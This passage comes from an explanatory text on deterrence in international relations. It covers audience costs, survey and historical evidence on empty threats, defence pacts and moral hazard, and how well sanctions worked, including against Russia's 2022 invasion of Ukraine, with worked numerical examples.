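| Tying hands, penalty above 3 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 25% |
| Tying hands, penalty of at most 2 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 37.5% |
| Sinking 0.1 under a rule fixed in advance | 15.4 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.5% |

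Tying hands with a large penalty is best for the leader because she rarely or never incurs it. But it leads to twice as many wars as sinking costs does, because a quarter of challengers attack anyway, and a hesitant leader who would otherwise have let them have the island now has to fight them.

A leader who can create only a small penalty, such as 2 in this example, is worse off on average than if she could create none. A small penalty does not stop a hesitant leader from bluffing, so challengers learn nothing from her public stand, and she incurs the penalty when they call her bluff.

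Sawada and colleagues propose another method for states that cannot create large audience costs. Before the leader knows how much she will care about a future dispute, the state adopts a rule that sets what she must spend in each case. The rule keeps a hesitant leader from imitating a determined one, so the signal has to be visible but not expensive. If most leaders are determined, the state spends even less by having the *hesitant* ones spend the 0.1, and doing nothing then signals determination.

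They suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule, and point to the American system of defence readiness levels, which links levels of threat to visible and expensive preparations. But a hesitant leader has a strong reason to evade the rule, because it would have her admit her weakness just when a challenger is deciding whether to attack. She is also the one who knows how much she cares about the dispute, so challengers would have to believe that she couldn't misreport it.

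Real military preparations rarely fit either category neatly. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilization is a sunk cost but also ties a leader's hands, because it improves her chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. If mobilizing raised the first leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.85, war would be worth 0.5 instead of −3, and she would fight even without an audience cost. Slantchev found that bluffing is possible when one action does both, but it does not occur in models where a signal does only one.

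### Why an audience would punish retreat

Voters may have little reason to punish a leader for bluffing. As the political scientist Kenneth Schultz objected in 1999, anyone who has played poker knows a bluff can be a good move. An audience that understood this might forgive a leader whose bluff failed, and then she would have no audience cost to make her threats credible.

Alastair Smith offered one explanation in 1998 for why voters might punish a leader who backs down from a threat. Voters want competent leaders and learn about a leader's competence from how a crisis goes. If competent leaders are less likely to back down, backing down makes a leader look less competent and gives voters a reason to replace her.

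Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, asked what rule voters would choose in advance if they cared only about the outcome and the cost of war, and not about consistency. In their model, a leader privately learns her chance of winning a war and decides whether to demand more of a disputed territory. The other state then fights or makes an offer, and if it makes an offer, she accepts it or goes to war. The voters' rule sets her chance of staying in office after each outcome.

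Suppose that the leader's state starts with 40% of the territory, that a war harms her half as much as it harms an ordinary citizen, and that she values staying in office as much as the whole territory. The table gives the best rule for a less damaging war, in which each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value, and for a more damaging one, in which her citizens lose the equivalent of half its value and the other state loses 30%. Voters could lower all three chances in any row of the table by the same amount without changing what she does.

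| War | Stays in office if she makes no demand | If she makes a demand and then settles | If she fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| Expensive | 100% | 55% | 65% |

Under both rules, a leader who makes a demand and then settles does worse than one who never made it. Otherwise, leaders with a poor chance of winning would also make demands in the hope of a generous offer, and the other state would respond by offering less. When the losses from war are small, a leader following the rule makes a demand if her chance of winning is above 50%. The other state then offers her 60% of the territory, and she fights instead only if her chance is above 70%.

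Whether voters should punish settling more than fighting depends on how harmful war is. In the case where war is less harmful, wars sometimes happen, and voters punish fighting more so that the leader takes account of the harm a war does them. In the case where war is more harmful, they punish settling more, which makes the leader a tougher negotiator. The other state then offers her 85% of the territory, and she always accepts. So even voters who would rather not have had a crisis may do best by punishing settling more than fighting.

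This answers Schultz's objection only if voters can commit themselves to the rule. Once the crisis is over, dismissing the leader can't change what the other state offered, so voters who cared only about this crisis would have no reason to do it. Bystanders who threaten to punish an attacker face the same problem. Smith's account avoids it because voters gain by replacing a leader they have learned is incompetent.

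In these examples, voters know that the leader settled but not on what terms. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, also considered voters who know the terms. Those voters can threaten to punish the leader for accepting less than a certain share. The other state then offers exactly that share, she accepts, and the voters never have to punish her. The record would therefore show no leaders punished for a bad settlement, even though the threat of punishment had decided the outcome.

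### What audience costs cannot prevent

No audience cost can guarantee peace if two states together expect more from a war than there is to share. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, reached this result without assuming a particular order of offers and threats, by asking whether any procedure, including one run by a powerful mediator, could be certain to avoid war.

Such a procedure cannot test which states are strong, because the only test is war. A weak state can therefore claim to be strong at no risk. The settlement has to give every state at least what it would expect from a war if it were as strong as it might possibly be.

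Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, and the strongest version of each state expects to win 70% of the time and to lose 0.1 by fighting. Each must then receive at least 0.6, which adds up to 1.2, so no procedure can rule out war. If each side would instead lose 0.25 by fighting, they need only 0.45 each, and peace is possible. But if leaders alone decide and personally bear only 0.1 of that loss, they again demand 0.6 each. Whether peace is possible can therefore depend on how much leaders themselves lose in the wars they start.

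This is compatible with Fearon's model, in which audience costs affect who gives way and how often crises end in war. Liu's result concerns only whether the chance of war can be reduced to zero. A belligerence cost for fighting could help do that because it lowers a leader's expected gain from war.

### Promises not to attack

Leaders can also suffer audience costs for breaking promises, as Özyurt notes. If an agent publicly promises not to attack, the penalty for breaking that promise belongs with the other costs of aggression in the deterrence condition:

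g < r + n·q·p·s + a,

where a is the audience cost of breaking the promise. The market trader stood to gain 10 from threatening his neighbour and expected to lose 8. If he had promised his family that he would leave the neighbour alone, and breaking his word would cost him another 3, his expected loss would be 11 and he would hold back. An audience that punishes broken promises can therefore restrain a leader who has promised peace, while an audience that punishes empty threats can push a leader who has threatened war into fighting.

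A believable promise can also make the other side less dangerous, since a state that doesn't fear an attack has less reason to strike first. Fearon suggests that democracies may be able to ease this fear between them by signalling their intentions more clearly.

Sinking costs can support a promise too. A state might pull its troops back from a border or destroy some of its weapons, which it would be reluctant to do if it were planning an attack. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) applies Fearon's distinction to these institutions, which may influence states by creating commitments or serving as costly signals. A state that signs a treaty and pays for inspections could be both making a commitment and sending a costly signal.

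Coercive threats also depend on assurances that those who comply will be spared. Suppose an extortionist demands 5 from a neighbour and threatens to do 10 worth of damage if he refuses. If the neighbour thinks there is a 60% chance of being attacked even after paying, he expects to lose 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11 by paying and only 10 by refusing, so he refuses. An extortionist who would lose face by attacking someone who had paid is more likely to collect, so an audience that makes promises of peace believable can also make extortion more profitable.

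Promises of restraint may be easier to escape than threats. A leader who threatened war and did nothing has to explain why, but one who promised peace and then attacked can say the other side provoked her. If the trader persuades two thirds of his family that the neighbour started it, only the rest think less of him, and the cost of breaking his promise falls from 3 to 1. His expected loss is then 9, and the threat is worth making after all. His family may also be more forgiving if they share in the profits from the corner pitch.

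A promise that an agent cannot easily escape can be dangerous because it can lock the agent into restraint. If the trader would lose his family's respect for using force under any circumstances, the neighbour can move his stall a little further onto the trader's pitch each week. To avoid this, the trader could promise not to attack unless the neighbour encroaches first, but that would give him an obvious excuse for breaking his word.

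## What surveys and past crises show about audience costs

Measuring an audience cost requires comparing how people react to a leader who threatens and then backs down with how they would have reacted if she had never made the threat. Past crises rarely allow this comparison because leaders choose when to threaten. In a survey, the researcher decides whether the leader in the scenario makes a threat.

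### Surveys about an imaginary crisis

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) told Americans about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the American president had said he would stay out, and did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back by force, but did nothing when they continued. The invasion succeeded in both versions, which differed only in whether the president made the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat.

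Tomz found this penalty under a wide range of conditions. It increased as the crisis escalated, but only after fighting had begun. Trager and Vavreck point out that in his data, adding a display of force to a verbal threat made no detectable difference to the penalty. This is a problem for Fearon's model, in which audience costs grow while the two sides are still deciding whether to fight.

Trager and Vavreck found that presidents can raise the penalty for backing down, before any fighting starts, by making their threats more specific. In their survey experiments, a president who backed down from a specific threat lost more approval than one who backed down from a vague one. They contrast George H. W. Bush's statement in 1990 that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with John F. Kennedy's announcement in 1962 that ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba would be turned back.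 Bush's statement was vaguer, so he would probably have found it easier than Kennedy to explain doing nothing.

The surveys also measured approval after every other outcome of a crisis, including war. The results showed that a president may do better to fight and lose than to back down. Presidents were most popular when the other state gave in.

The president's party had little effect on the penalty for an empty threat, but Democratic presidents were more popular than Republicans after a lost war, and Republicans were more popular after a peaceful outcome, particularly among independent voters. A Democrat whose opponents in Congress criticized his policy could gain by fighting a losing war instead of staying out of the crisis, while a Republican had a strong incentive to stay out.

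Lower approval in a survey does not necessarily mean that a leader will lose office. Trager and Vavreck cite 2004 research by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, which found that democratic leaders did not stay in office longer after winning a war than after losing one. This may be because leaders avoid the wars that would hurt them most, or because voters decide mainly on other issues.

### Punishing the retreat or the threat

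In Tomz's survey, the president who made an empty threat both threatened to use force and went back on his word, and people could have disapproved of either. The other president did neither. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) designed an experiment to separate disapproval of the inconsistency from disapproval of making a threat at all, which they called the "belligerence cost". They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

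A third story, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out, helps to separate disapproval of the threat from disapproval of backing down. Suppose 60% of people approve of a president who stays out, 52% of one who threatens and fights, and 40% of one who threatens and backs down. The usual comparison, between staying out and backing down, gives an audience cost of 20 points. But the president who kept his word also loses 8 points, so inconsistency accounts for only 12. This division is imperfect, because people who read about a war may be judging the war as well as the threat.

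The distinction matters because the two penalties have opposite effects once a target has refused. Suppose a leader values an island at 10 and war at −3, and a survey shows that threatening and then backing down would leave her 5 worse off than staying out.

| Reason for the penalty of 5 | Retreat | War | If the target refuses | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She broke her word | −5 | −3 | She fights | 23% |
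| She made a threat | −5 | −8 | She retreats | 50% |

In the second case, she bears the penalty even if the target gives in, so a successful threat is worth only 5 to her. She therefore has more reason not to threaten, but the target has less reason to believe any threat she makes. If earlier surveys counted belligerence costs as inconsistency costs, they overstated how well audiences make threats credible and understated how well audiences prevent them.

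Some citizens punish a leader for making a threat, and others for backing down from it. Kertzer and Brutger found that the balance between the two penalties varied considerably with the leader's constituency. *Trade Rage*, which examines threats to raise tariffs, describes some people as objecting to threats in general and others as objecting to backing down because it looks weak. A leader therefore has a reason to stay quiet at the start of a crisis if her supporters dislike threats, and a reason to keep going after making a threat if they despise weakness.

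The usual explanation for audience costs is that voters want to protect their country's reputation, but voters may, as Smith suggested, simply think that a president who makes an empty threat is incompetent. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that the stories in earlier experiments did not separate several reasons for disapproval. The people who explained their answers to Tomz mentioned the president's inconsistency, his damaged credibility and his incompetence, so their comments do not settle which explanation is right.

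Real leaders can also offer excuses that the president in Tomz's story did not have. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2009 that audience costs were much smaller when a president could cite new information that justified backing down. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there, so voters would have had little reason to punish Reagan for not attacking.

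### Looking for the penalty in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. They found no clear case in which the public opposed using force before a threat and then punished the leader for failing to use it, which would have been the best evidence. They then examined several crises that looked especially favourable to the theory, asking whether people objected to a broken threat or to the policy itself.

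The Suez crisis of 1956 resembles Tomz's scenario. After Egypt nationalized the canal, Britain and France issued an ultimatum demanding that Egypt pull its forces back from the canal and let theirs occupy positions along it. When Egypt refused, Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but they stopped within a week under heavy financial pressure from the United States. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% of the British public approved of how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

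Eden's critics on the left attacked him for using force, and a small group on the right attacked him for stopping. Neither group made much of the gap between his words and his actions. This is evidence against a large, automatic penalty for backing down, although Eden had an excuse because everyone could see that Britain's most important ally had forced him to stop. The episode also shows how hard it is to find a pure case of backing down, because Britain had used some force before it gave up.

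Jimmy Carter did lose support during the Iran hostage crisis, but the public had turned against his policy before he threatened force. In April 1980, five months after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, he warned that military action was the only step left if sanctions failed. A rescue mission failed a week later, and no other military action followed. His ratings fell, and he lost the election in November. But in March, before the threat, 60% already thought he should have taken stronger action. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had failed to match his actions to his threats. They also note that the polls never asked about this, so people may have minded without having a chance to say so.

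The 1962 border war between India and China was the best case for the theory. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had published his government's uncompromising letters to China in 1959, and the public was furious with China. He reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded that Nehru had become trapped by public feeling he had helped to arouse. Snyder and Borghard disagree, because Nehru wanted a hard line anyway and ordered troops into forward positions at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down.

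Scholars disagree about whether the Cuban missile crisis shows audience costs at work. Gibler and Hutchison (2011), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, treat it as one of the clearest examples, because Kennedy announced on television what he would do and voters would then have punished him for retreating. Snyder and Borghard think it fits the theory only superficially. The Soviet Union backed down after the speech, but American military power, or concessions that Kennedy may have made in private, could also explain why.

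Snyder and Borghard give four reasons why audience costs so rarely seem to matter. The first is that leaders avoid making threats that would trap them. They leave the time, place and form of their response vague, so that they can later say the other side has not done what they warned against, or that they have already responded in some lesser way. This vagueness fits Trager and Vavreck's finding that vague threats are safer to abandon. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threats that created a commitment the leader did not already have.

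Domestic audiences also care more about the policy than about whether a leader is consistent. People who never wanted a war are relieved when the leader backs down. The third reason is that people care about national honour but may feel humiliated whether or not the leader has made a threat. In early April 1980, before Carter's warning of military action, 71% of Americans agreed that the Iranian leader had made the United States look weak and helpless.

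Finally, an authoritarian government may not understand the pressures on a democratic leader. Mao Zedong took criticism in the Indian press as a sign that India's government supported Tibetan rebels. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, watched British opinion closely during the Suez crisis and saw a huge demonstration in Trafalgar Square against the war. He had no reason to think that the same people would punish Eden for not fighting.

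The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after finding no evidence of audience costs in a dozen crises between great powers, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*.

### Why a large penalty might leave no trace

Kenneth Schultz explained in 2001 why historians might find little evidence of audience costs. Leaders who would suffer badly for backing down take care to avoid having to, so those who do back down are mostly leaders who face a small penalty.

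Suppose ten leaders, with audience costs of 1 through 10, threaten to seize the island. All ten targets refuse, and war is worth −3 to each leader. The leaders with costs of 1 and 2 retreat, those with costs of 4 or more fight, and the one with a cost of 3 is indifferent. If she fights too, a historian who looks only at the two retreats will find an average audience cost of 1.5, although the average for all ten leaders is 5.5. A leader who foresees a refusal may not make the threat, in which case the historian can't observe her audience cost.

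Snyder and Borghard reply that the theory requires leaders to take a real risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats. They also looked for signs that people expected punishment. If leaders stand firm because they fear their own voters, some of them should have worried in private about how voters would react, and some of their opponents should have tried to work out how angry those voters would be if the leader backed down. Schultz's argument explains why punishment is rare, but not why there is so little sign of people expecting it.

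The surveys and the histories therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Survey respondents are told plainly that a president made a threat and didn't carry it out, while voters in a real crisis hear excuses, party arguments and news about the economy. Many people probably do dislike empty threats, as Tomz found, but that dislike seems too weak, or too easy for leaders to avoid, to decide many crises by itself.

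### What the records of disputes show

Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, compared many disputes and found that states with stronger domestic audiences tended to win. Their results strongly supported Fearon's model, except that military capabilities also affected who won.

According to Gibler and Hutchison, neither side backed down in 1,340 of the 1,463 disputes, or 92%. The side that started the dispute backed down in 38 cases and its target in 85. Snyder and Borghard cite another problem with databases of this kind, which Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser identified in 2010. In many of the disputes they include, no leader made a threat that could have created an audience cost.

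Democracies might also win because of what their disputes are about. Gibler and Hutchison point out that most democracies have settled borders, so their leaders rarely have to fight over territory. They can choose disputes that their voters support and in which the other side has less at stake. In disputes from 1816 to 2001, Gibler and Hutchison found that targets were much more likely to respond with force or threats of their own when the dispute was about territory. Democracies that started territorial disputes did no better than other states, and often did worse. If audience costs gave democracies a large advantage in every kind of crisis, that advantage should have appeared in territorial disputes too.

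Dictators can have audiences too, since a general who backs down may lose the support of the officers who keep him in power. Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy could make threats about as credibly as democracies. The exceptions were unstable autocracies and dictatorships built around one person. New democracies also had trouble making credible threats. In Partell and Palmer's data, limits on a leader's power predicted the outcome better than whether the state was a democracy.

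Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco used data on 179 pairs of countries to estimate audience costs, the penalty a leader suffers for backing down, from each country's behavior in disputes rather than using democracy as a stand-in. All their estimates implied that backing down hurts leaders. Democracies had larger penalties on average, but some autocracies, including Belarus and Turkmenistan, also had large ones. In the most autocratic group, countries with legal procedures for removing the leader had an average penalty of 12, in the model's units of payoff, compared with 8 for those without. Among the less autocratic countries that had no rival state, those with directly elected leaders averaged 17.

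A long-standing enemy seems to make voters more forgiving of leaders who back down. In South Korea, India and Israel, the penalties for backing down were moderate by the standards of democracies. This is surprising if people punish retreat to protect national honour, because retreating from an old enemy should be especially embarrassing. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that people who live under constant threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war.

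The table adds the model's other predictions to the finding that a larger audience cost usually leads a country to start more disputes.

| Predicted effect of a larger audience cost | Share of directed pairs |
|---|---|
| The country starts disputes more often | 81% |
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
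| The pair is at peace more of the time | 65% |

Higher penalties do not always make peace more likely. The model predicts that North and South Korea would be at peace more of the time, by about 8 percentage points, if both countries' penalties rose by roughly two units. However, a one-unit rise in Lebanon's penalty alone would reduce the chance of peace between Israel and Lebanon by about 10 points. Israel and Lebanon would both start fewer disputes, but those that did break out would last three to four months longer over the range of penalties examined.

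This is the best available estimate of how audience costs affect the frequency of conflict, but it does not answer Snyder and Borghard's objections. The model counts as an audience cost anything that makes backing down unpleasant for a country, apart from the situation it ends up in. It therefore cannot distinguish voters' anger about losing an island from their anger about a broken threat. The model also treats each country's penalty as fixed, so it cannot account for a leader who keeps the penalty small by making a vague threat.

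### Restraint is different from credibility

An audience that makes a leader's threats more believable mostly restrains her opponents, and may do nothing to stop her from making threats. In the deterrence condition, the target's audience cost raises r, the retaliation an aggressor expects, because a target that would suffer for backing down is more likely to fight.

Belligerence costs should restrain leaders, but public disapproval has not always stopped them. In September 1956, 49% of the British public opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops, and 34% supported it. Eden issued an ultimatum the next month anyway. By December, 49% thought that Britain had been right to take military action, so he faced less of the penalty he might have feared. When Bill Clinton threatened to invade Haiti in 1994, only 31% of Americans supported intervention. He went ahead, and Haiti's leaders gave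 in.

However, restraint had already failed in these cases. Schultz's argument applies to belligerence costs as much as to audience costs. A leader who fears punishment for threatening may never threaten, so historians have no crisis to study. Surveys are a better guide to whether the penalty exists, but they can't show how many threats it prevents.

The audience may also want more aggression than the leader does, in which case the leader may lose support by showing restraint. In November 1979, 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By April 1980, 51% supported a military strike if Iran tried the hostages, even if the strike endangered them. Carter's advisers felt that the public was losing patience, and this helped push him towards threatening force.

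Voters can restrain a leader more directly by holding her to a promise of peace. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, adapted Tomz's survey and found that people punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in, but less than one who makes an empty threat. This suggests that a, the penalty for breaking a promise not to attack, is real but smaller than the penalty that pushes a leader to carry out a threat. The penalty for breaking the promise might be larger if the attack were unprovoked, since a president who breaks a promise to stay out may be helping the victim of an invasion.

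## Allies and sanctions as punishment by third parties

Voters who dislike a war can make it unpleasant for their own leader, but a foreign state can prevent the attacker from winning. It can send troops or weapons to the target, which lowers the attacker's chance of success, or cut off trade, which makes even a successful attack less profitable. States that intervene in these ways risk far more than a market trader who complains about a bully.

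### How a possible intervention changes the attack

Suppose an attacker wants territory worth 10 and would lose 4 by fighting for it. It has a 0.7 chance of winning if the target fights alone and a 0.3 chance if the target's ally joins in. If the ally intervenes with probability i, attacking is worth

10 × [0.7(1 − i) + 0.3i] − 4 = 3 − 4i,

so the attacker holds back if i is above 0.75. But it may have other options. Suzanne Werner argued in 2000 that attackers limit their aims to keep third parties out of a war. She had put the general idea to Emory Report in 1998, saying that states choose their demands according to what they think they can get.

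| Move | Prize | Chance that the ally intervenes | Chance of winning if it does | Loss from fighting | Worth to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full invasion | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Seizing half the territory | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Invasion that is nearly over before the ally arrives | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 2.2 |

The ally deters a full invasion but not a smaller or faster one. If the attacker takes half the territory instead of all of it, deterrence has partly worked, although the target may not consider that a success.

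*Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention* (Yuen 2009) showed that a target may also make concessions when it is certain that a third party will intervene to help it. Suppose the attacker in the example wants the territory badly enough to fight the ally too. The target would have a 0.7 chance of keeping territory worth 10 but would lose 4 by fighting, so war is worth 3 to it. Giving up half the territory would leave it with 5. A concession is therefore poor evidence that the target doubted its ally.

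*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* finds that outsiders make conflict more likely when they make war less destructive for everyone. If they cut the attacker's loss from 4 to 2, the value of the full invasion to the attacker rises from −0.2 to 1.8.

### Why observed interventions are mostly failures of deterrence

Like audience costs, defence pacts leave little evidence when they work. IGCC's *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements* points out that a pact is never used as long as it deters attackers. Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, similarly argues that the prospect of a large outside intervention can stop a civil war from starting.

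Suppose 100 states would attack their neighbours if no one else would get involved. Fear of intervention stops 90 of them, the other ten attack, and third parties intervene against eight. A study of only the wars would include the eight interventions that followed failed deterrence, but none of the 90 cases in which deterrence worked.

This selection effect can make a close ally look less effective than a distant one. In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Fearon argued that a state willing to challenge a target with an obviously committed defender is probably unusually determined, so a last-minute warning is less likely to stop it. In a hypothetical group of 100 potential challengers, 60 start a crisis when the target has a distant ally. A warning turns back 50 of them, and ten attack. When the target has a close ally, only 20 start a crisis, a warning turns back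 12, and eight attack. The close ally prevents more attacks, but its warnings succeed 60% of the time, compared with 83% for the distant ally's.

According to Fearon (2002), researchers who disagreed about how often such warnings work had mostly blamed one another's classification of historical cases. Classifying the cases more carefully would not remove the selection effect.

The same problem affects estimates of how often allies keep their promises. In 2000, Leeds, Long and Mitchell found that allies did so about three quarters of the time in wars from 1816 to 1944. In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann put the figure at about half, using wars up to 2003. Both figures probably understate how reliable allies are in general, because attackers prefer targets whose allies they expect to stay out.

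### Whether defence pacts deter

One way to avoid the selection effect is to include years in which no dispute began. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Ashley Leeds checked, for pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1944, whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. Disputes were less likely when the target had an ally that had promised to defend it. They were more likely when the challenger had an ally that had promised to join an attack, or when an outsider had promised the challenger that it would stay neutral.

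Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the period to 2001 and found that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports that challengers were 25% less likely to start a dispute when the target's allies were strong, and 31% less likely when those allies had similar foreign policies to the target's. These are relative reductions in a small risk. If four in every 1,000 pairs of states would otherwise have had a dispute in a given year, a 25% reduction prevents one.

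In *Do Alliances Really Deter*, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) challenged this evidence. They examined ten-year periods, recorded whether a state had formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared conflict before and after. Up to 1945, new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars. After 1945, they were associated with fewer disputes but not clearly with more or fewer wars. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* notes that Kenwick and colleagues did not claim to show causation, since states often seek allies because they expect trouble. A state that signs a pact in 1910 because its neighbour is arming may have more disputes afterwards even if the pact prevents some.

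Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their result survived many of the changes that Kenwick and colleagues made. They argued that the change that reversed it suits a test of whether alliances are a step towards war, but not a test of deterrence. James Morrow then reanalysed both sets of data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* He found signs that alliances provoke conflict only between sides with no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it where there is such a history.

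In an online textbook, however, Williams found no significant relationship between defensive alliances and who starts disputes, which he blames on his test's crude measure of alliances. On balance, a defence pact with a strong and like-minded ally probably reduces the risk of attack moderately. A new pact signed during a rivalry is much weaker evidence of safety.

### When protection makes an ally bolder

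Protection can create moral hazard, which means taking more risks because others will bear part of the loss. Suppose a state could start a war over a province worth 10. Alone, it would have a 0.4 chance of winning and would lose 5 by fighting, so the war is worth −1. With its protector's help, it would have a 0.7 chance and lose only 3, so the war is worth 4. If its rival offers a compromise worth 3, the state should accept if it is alone and refuse if it is sure of support.

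An ally can try to avoid encouraging aggression by the state it protects by promising help only if the other side attacks first. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally Provocateur*, note that many but not all treaties contain this condition, and that one might expect those without it to encourage aggression. But the condition works only if the protector can tell who started the war, and a protected state may be able to provoke its rival into striking first.

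Brett Benson's 2012 book *Constructing International Security* discusses another remedy: leaving the ally unsure how much help it will get. If the protector helps with probability h, war is worth −1 + 5h to the protected state, so it prefers the compromise when h is below 0.8. The attacker in the earlier example held back when the chance of intervention was above 0.75. A protector that wants to restrain both must therefore keep the attacker's estimate of h above 0.75 and its ally's below 0.8. If both hear the same statements and form the same estimate, that shared estimate must fall between 0.75 and 0.8, which would be hard to arrange.

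*Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) observes that Taiwan's policymakers watch the level of American commitment very closely. It also finds that a protector's statement of support can be believable because it risks emboldening the ally. If such statements only deterred the adversary, an insincere protector would make them as readily as a sincere one, so they would reveal nothing about its sincerity. A protector that doesn't want to fight has a reason to keep quiet only if its words might draw it into a war. A more powerful protector can therefore make war more likely, because it may deter the adversary so effectively that its statements no longer show whether it is sincere.

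Johnson and Leeds found that members of defence pacts were no more likely to attack, which suggests that moral hazard is not the usual result. However, an emboldened state may refuse to compromise until its rival attacks, and data on who started the dispute would then show it as the victim.

### How often sanctions work

Most third parties are unwilling to fight for a stranger, so they turn to sanctions. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg compiled the best-known record of these. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Their 2007 edition gives these results:

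| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratization | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Sanctions against military adventures, the category closest to punishing aggression, did worst, although 19 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

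Robert Pape argued in 1997 that even these rates were far too high. He accepted only five of the 40 successes that an earlier edition had counted among its 115 cases, a success rate of about 4%. He thought that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others and that the target had never conceded in another eight. Six were trade disputes, and he could not determine the result in three. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions had contributed to the result. The second question matters more for deterrence, since a penalty can help to deter an attacker without being enough by itself.

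These figures mostly describe sanctions that a state went on to impose, so they are subject to the same selection effect as the figures on war. Suppose 100 states are threatened with sanctions. Forty give in to the threat, and 15 of the other 60 give in after sanctions begin. Sanctions then worked in 25% of the cases where they were imposed, but threats and sanctions together worked in 55% of all cases. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi therefore recorded threats as well, in a dataset of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that many disputes end at the threat stage, and that targets concede more at that stage than after sanctions begin. Even data on threats omit potential aggressors that held back because they expected sanctions, since they were never threatened.

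Third parties also have reasons to impose sanctions that will not reverse an attack. *Optimal Sanctions* (2023), by Edoardo Grillo and Antonio Nicolò, models an outside state that can deter an attacker by signing a pact with the defender, let the attacker win and impose moderate sanctions, or send military aid and impose heavy sanctions. The model assumes that victory makes the attacker more confident, and that the harm to the outsider rises at an increasing rate with that confidence. Suppose the attacker's confidence starts at 0.5, a war is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, and the harm equals the square of the confidence. War then raises the average harm from 0.25 to 0.34, so the outsider would prefer no war.

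### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine had no defence pact with the United States or its allies when Russia gathered troops near the Ukrainian border in 2021. In December, President Joe Biden threatened severe economic penalties but ruled out sending American troops to fight. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, warned of "massive consequences and severe cost". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked for sanctions before any attack, but Western governments held most of them back so that Russia would still have something to lose by invading. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

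The response was larger than many had expected. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut several banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and restricted exports of technology. They also sent Ukraine many weapons. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March that nobody predicting the sanctions had foreseen the freeze on reserves. If he meant it, Russia had underestimated s, the harm each punisher would do. It also seems to have expected a quick victory, which would have given third parties little time to affect the outcome.

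Sanctions damaged Russia's economy but did not cripple it. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by 1% to 2%, then grew by more than 3% in 2023, helped by oil sales and military spending.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is only weak evidence that threats of sanctions don't deter, partly because people study this case precisely because deterrence failed. Biden said that March that sanctions never deter, although members of his administration had described deterrence as the purpose of the sanctions a month earlier. But suppose the threat reduced the chance of an invasion from 90% to 60%, which would be a large effect. Someone who initially thought the threat was equally likely to have had this effect or none should still, after the invasion, believe there is a 40% chance that it had the effect.

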